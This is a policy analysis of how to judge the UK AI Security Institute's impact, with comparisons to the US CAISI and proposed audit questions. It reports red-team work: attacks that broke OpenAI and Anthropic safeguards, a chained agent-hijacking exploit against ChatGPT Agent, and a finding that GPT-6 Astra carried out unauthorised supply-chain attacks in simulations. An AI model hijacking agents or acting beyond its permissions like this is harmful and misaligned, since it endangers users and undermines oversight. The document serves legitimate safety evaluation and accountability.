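AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until the summer of 2026. In its annual report for 2025 to 2026, DSIT (2026) told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, secured access agreements with the major developers and grown to over 100 technical staff. It named the publication of the Frontier AI Trends Report as the "key achievement". The testing and the publication are activities, and the access agreements and staff growth are preparation for them.

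DSIT listed AISI's work under the heading "technology you can trust", whose only indicator was the share of British adults who had recently come across potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That share was 66% in summer 2025, down from 68% a year earlier. The survey covers about 50 kinds of online harm, most of which AISI does not work on, so the figure would probably have been the same without AISI. DSIT was more precise about other projects, reporting, for example, that an AI tool for analysing public consultations had saved 2,418 staff hours.

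AISI's own reviews have the same weakness. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung counted 16 models tested by November 2024 and welcomed the government's plan to give AISI a basis in law, which the institute still lacks two years later. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director listed ten achievements (Beaumont, 2025). Only two clearly involve a change by people outside the institute: developers repaired faults, and other organisations used AISI's tools.

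The most detailed evidence about the repairs comes from the companies. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* simply refers readers to posts by OpenAI and Anthropic.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports about the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some led to product changes, and others to better enforcement of OpenAI's rules or further training of its filters. But OpenAI's other testing of these safeguards took more than 5,000 hours. OpenAI had also given AISI information that a criminal would not have and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

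Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack by government testers that led the company to redesign a safeguard, because blocking only that attack would have left similar ones possible. The company did not say whether the British or the American team found it. Anthropic also pays members of the public to report faults, and finds that they send many varied reports while specialist teams find subtler problems.

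Both companies benefit from appearing cooperative, so their accounts are probably generous to the institutes. But the companies had to admit faults in their own products, which makes the basic facts easier to believe.

Others can exaggerate such claims when they repeat them. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, wrote that OpenAI had fixed all of the dozen or so faults AISI found before it released GPT-5. OpenAI's account does not go that far. Totals can also mislead. Beaumont reported "dozens" of vulnerabilities from the tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, but 62,000 from an exercise on AI agents with the security company Grey Swan. Thousands of successful attacks may exploit the same weakness, so the number of separate repairs would be more useful.

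| Claim about AISI | Who makes it | Level | What would probably have happened without AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has tested more than 30 models | AISI and DSIT | Activity | Developers and private evaluators would have tested most of them, and ministers would have had to trust the results |
| Its reports improved OpenAI's safeguards | OpenAI | Influence | OpenAI would have found some of the faults later; attackers might never have found others |
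| Government testers made Anthropic redesign a safeguard | Anthropic | Influence | The weakness might have lasted much longer, since finding it took expertise and unusual access |
| Other institutes, evaluators and developers use Inspect | AISI, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri | Influence | They would have used other software, and comparing results would be harder |
| Its test of Claude Mythos Preview helped ministers warn businesses | AISI's report and the ministers' letter | Influence | Anthropic's announcement would still have caused alarm, but ministers would have had less evidence of their own |
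| Its work strengthens safeguards in real systems | The government | Influence, and perhaps outcome | Developers would still have improved safeguards, but nobody knows by how much |

The last claim comes from the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI found that one model's safeguards took 40 times as long to break as those of a model released six months earlier, which is consistent with the claim. But AISI had both advised developers and measured the result, and it did not estimate how much it had contributed to the improvement.

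An auditor could replace some of this guesswork by comparing lists of faults. Suppose AISI finds 12 faults in a safeguard, and the developer's own testers, working separately, find 20. If nine faults are on both lists, the developer would have missed three without AISI.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both teams missed. AISI found nine of the developer's 20 faults, or 45%. If the 12 faults AISI found in total are also 45% of all that exist, there are about 27. Together the two teams found 23, which leaves about four. The true number missed is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults.

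Any assessment of the AI Security Institute (AISI) also has to include the risks it caused. Its July 2026 hacking exercise led to 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm and published an account of its mistakes, which counts in its favour. It also said it intended to have METR review the incident independently, so an auditor should check that the review took place and that AISI acted on the findings.

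### The American centre's record

CAISI has one of the best-documented successes of any institute. In July 2025 it worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its user, and found two new flaws. Its testers first thought attackers could not exploit them, but then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and this worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

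Finding this attack took experts in both ordinary hacking and AI, so a team with only one kind might have missed it. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also says the centre's research led to concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it cites the companies' own posts, so its statement adds no independent evidence.

AISI has a broader public record than CAISI, but also a much larger budget. It has also published results that embarrass American developers. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. No American company had reason to object to that result, so it does not show how CAISI would handle one that American companies disliked.

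CAISI's link to export controls may give it more influence over releases than AISI has, but outsiders can't measure that influence while the American review framework is secret.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Evidence that would reveal it | AISI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reports always come out after release | Dates of access, warning to the developer, release and publication for each model | Mixed |
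| No finding that a company dislikes | Published results set against the company's own claims; a confidential list of withheld findings | Has published several unflattering findings |
| Staff leave for the companies they tested | Yearly figures on where leavers go and what they had tested | Not enough public evidence to judge |
| Advice gets no reply | A log of each piece of advice, with the date and content of the reply | Quick public response to the November 2026 letter, but no duty to reply |
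| Companies refuse access without anyone knowing | A list of requests, refusals and restrictions | In 2024, MPs had to ask the government to name companies that refused |

A report's publication date may not show when an institute tested a model. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on AISI's evaluations. AISI published its own report 25 days later, and until then readers had to rely on OpenAI's account of the tests. Another AISI report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), came out on 1 December, after GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November.

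A late report does little damage if the developer got the warning in time to act, though hospitals and banks may still lose weeks of preparation. The log should therefore record who received a warning and when, as well as the publication date.

Another way to check whether an institute reports unwelcome findings is to compare its results with the developer's, as the case of GPT-6 Astra shows. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* reported that, across the company's own tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be true, because AISI tested a narrower kind of behaviour and switched off the filters meant to block it. Without AISI's work, the public would have had a more reassuring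 picture of the model.

Some movement of staff between AISI and the companies is useful. AISI recruits from OpenAI and Google, and most of its employees earn no more than £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times, so some will probably return to industry. But a tester who hopes for a job at a company may test its models too leniently. AISI could require testers to declare job talks with a company and immediately stop testing its models.

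Developers' refusals to give an institute early access are the easiest sign to hide. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a parliamentary committee wanted the government to name any developer that had refused, contrary to the agreement at Bletchley. A yearly list of refusals would make such a request unnecessary.

### Should AISI rely less on testing before release?

In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that AISI should depend less on early access, which it had briefly lost in September at the White House's request. Two of their proposals would give it more work that doesn't require a developer's permission.

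The first concerns AI assurance, which means independently checking AI systems for the companies and public bodies that build or use them. AISI would develop Inspect into a standard tool, so that new testing firms would not have to build their own. It would also help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, where the government may want a British supplier. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that met them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that the British industry, which adds a little over £1 billion a year to the economy, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

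The second proposal is for research on verification, such as ways to check that companies and countries keep agreements about AI, and on identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. AISI would work with the research agency ARIA, helping to choose projects and lending technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They cite tomsmilton's blog post *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, which presents these technologies as tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

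Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, warned in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's capacity to check them. He called for public, standardised testing tools.

The proposal for the assurance market overlaps with existing policy. DSIT had already planned to work with AISI on assurance research. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, AISI and the National Physical Laboratory now lead the innovation and measurement work in a national consortium. The proposal to certify firms goes further than that policy. Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* explains that the government wants to certify individual professionals first and accredit firms later.

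Weak demand may be a bigger obstacle to AI assurance than a lack of tools. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that laws such as the EU's AI Act have created some of the incentive to buy assurance. In defence and security, Imperial College London found buyers were confused about what was on offer, short of money and slowed by procurement rules. Although AISI can make testing cheaper, it cannot make anyone pay for it. If it helped particular firms to grow, it might become reluctant to criticise them.

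The case for keeping pre-release testing central is that few others can do it. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the country's early access "really, really unique" and said that only the United States had similar access. A private firm can test a product on sale, but it usually can't obtain an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Fixing a flaw before release also protects users from the first day, and a warning about an open-weight model is most useful before anyone has downloaded the model.

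The companies' experience suggests that AISI should keep its deep access to closed models at the centre of its work, but use it throughout a model's life. OpenAI concluded that continuing cooperation can achieve more than a single pre-launch test, and CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent included attacks on the released product. Using access throughout a model's life would also make a few missed weeks before a launch less damaging.

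Verification research is a better second priority than the assurance market, because companies have less reason to pay for it and the research would stay useful if AISI lost early access again. ARIA could provide most of the money. After three years, the government could judge the programme by whether any company or country had used one of its methods to check an agreement, rather than by its number of papers. AISI could support the assurance market by maintaining Inspect and publishing its methods, and leave others to promote British firms.

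### Ten questions for a yearly review

A parliamentary committee or national auditor could ask any institute these questions. Someone with a security clearance should check the secret parts of the answers, and the committee should ask developers and ministers to confirm what the institute says about them.

1. What did a developer, minister or public service change this year because of the institute's work?
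2. Which of the faults it reported did developers repair, how long did they take, and did the institute test the repairs?
3. How many of those faults had the developer or another tester already found?
4. For each model, when did the institute get access, warn the developer and publish its findings, and when did the model go on sale?
5. Which companies or governments refused, delayed or restricted access?
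6. Which findings did the institute withhold or change, at whose request, and when will it reconsider?
7. Which of its findings contradicted a developer's own claims?
8. What advice did it give ministers, and which advice is still waiting for a reply?
9. How many employees joined from or left for companies whose models it tests, and what had they worked on?
10. What went wrong in the institute's own tests, and has anyone independent checked that it fixed the causes?
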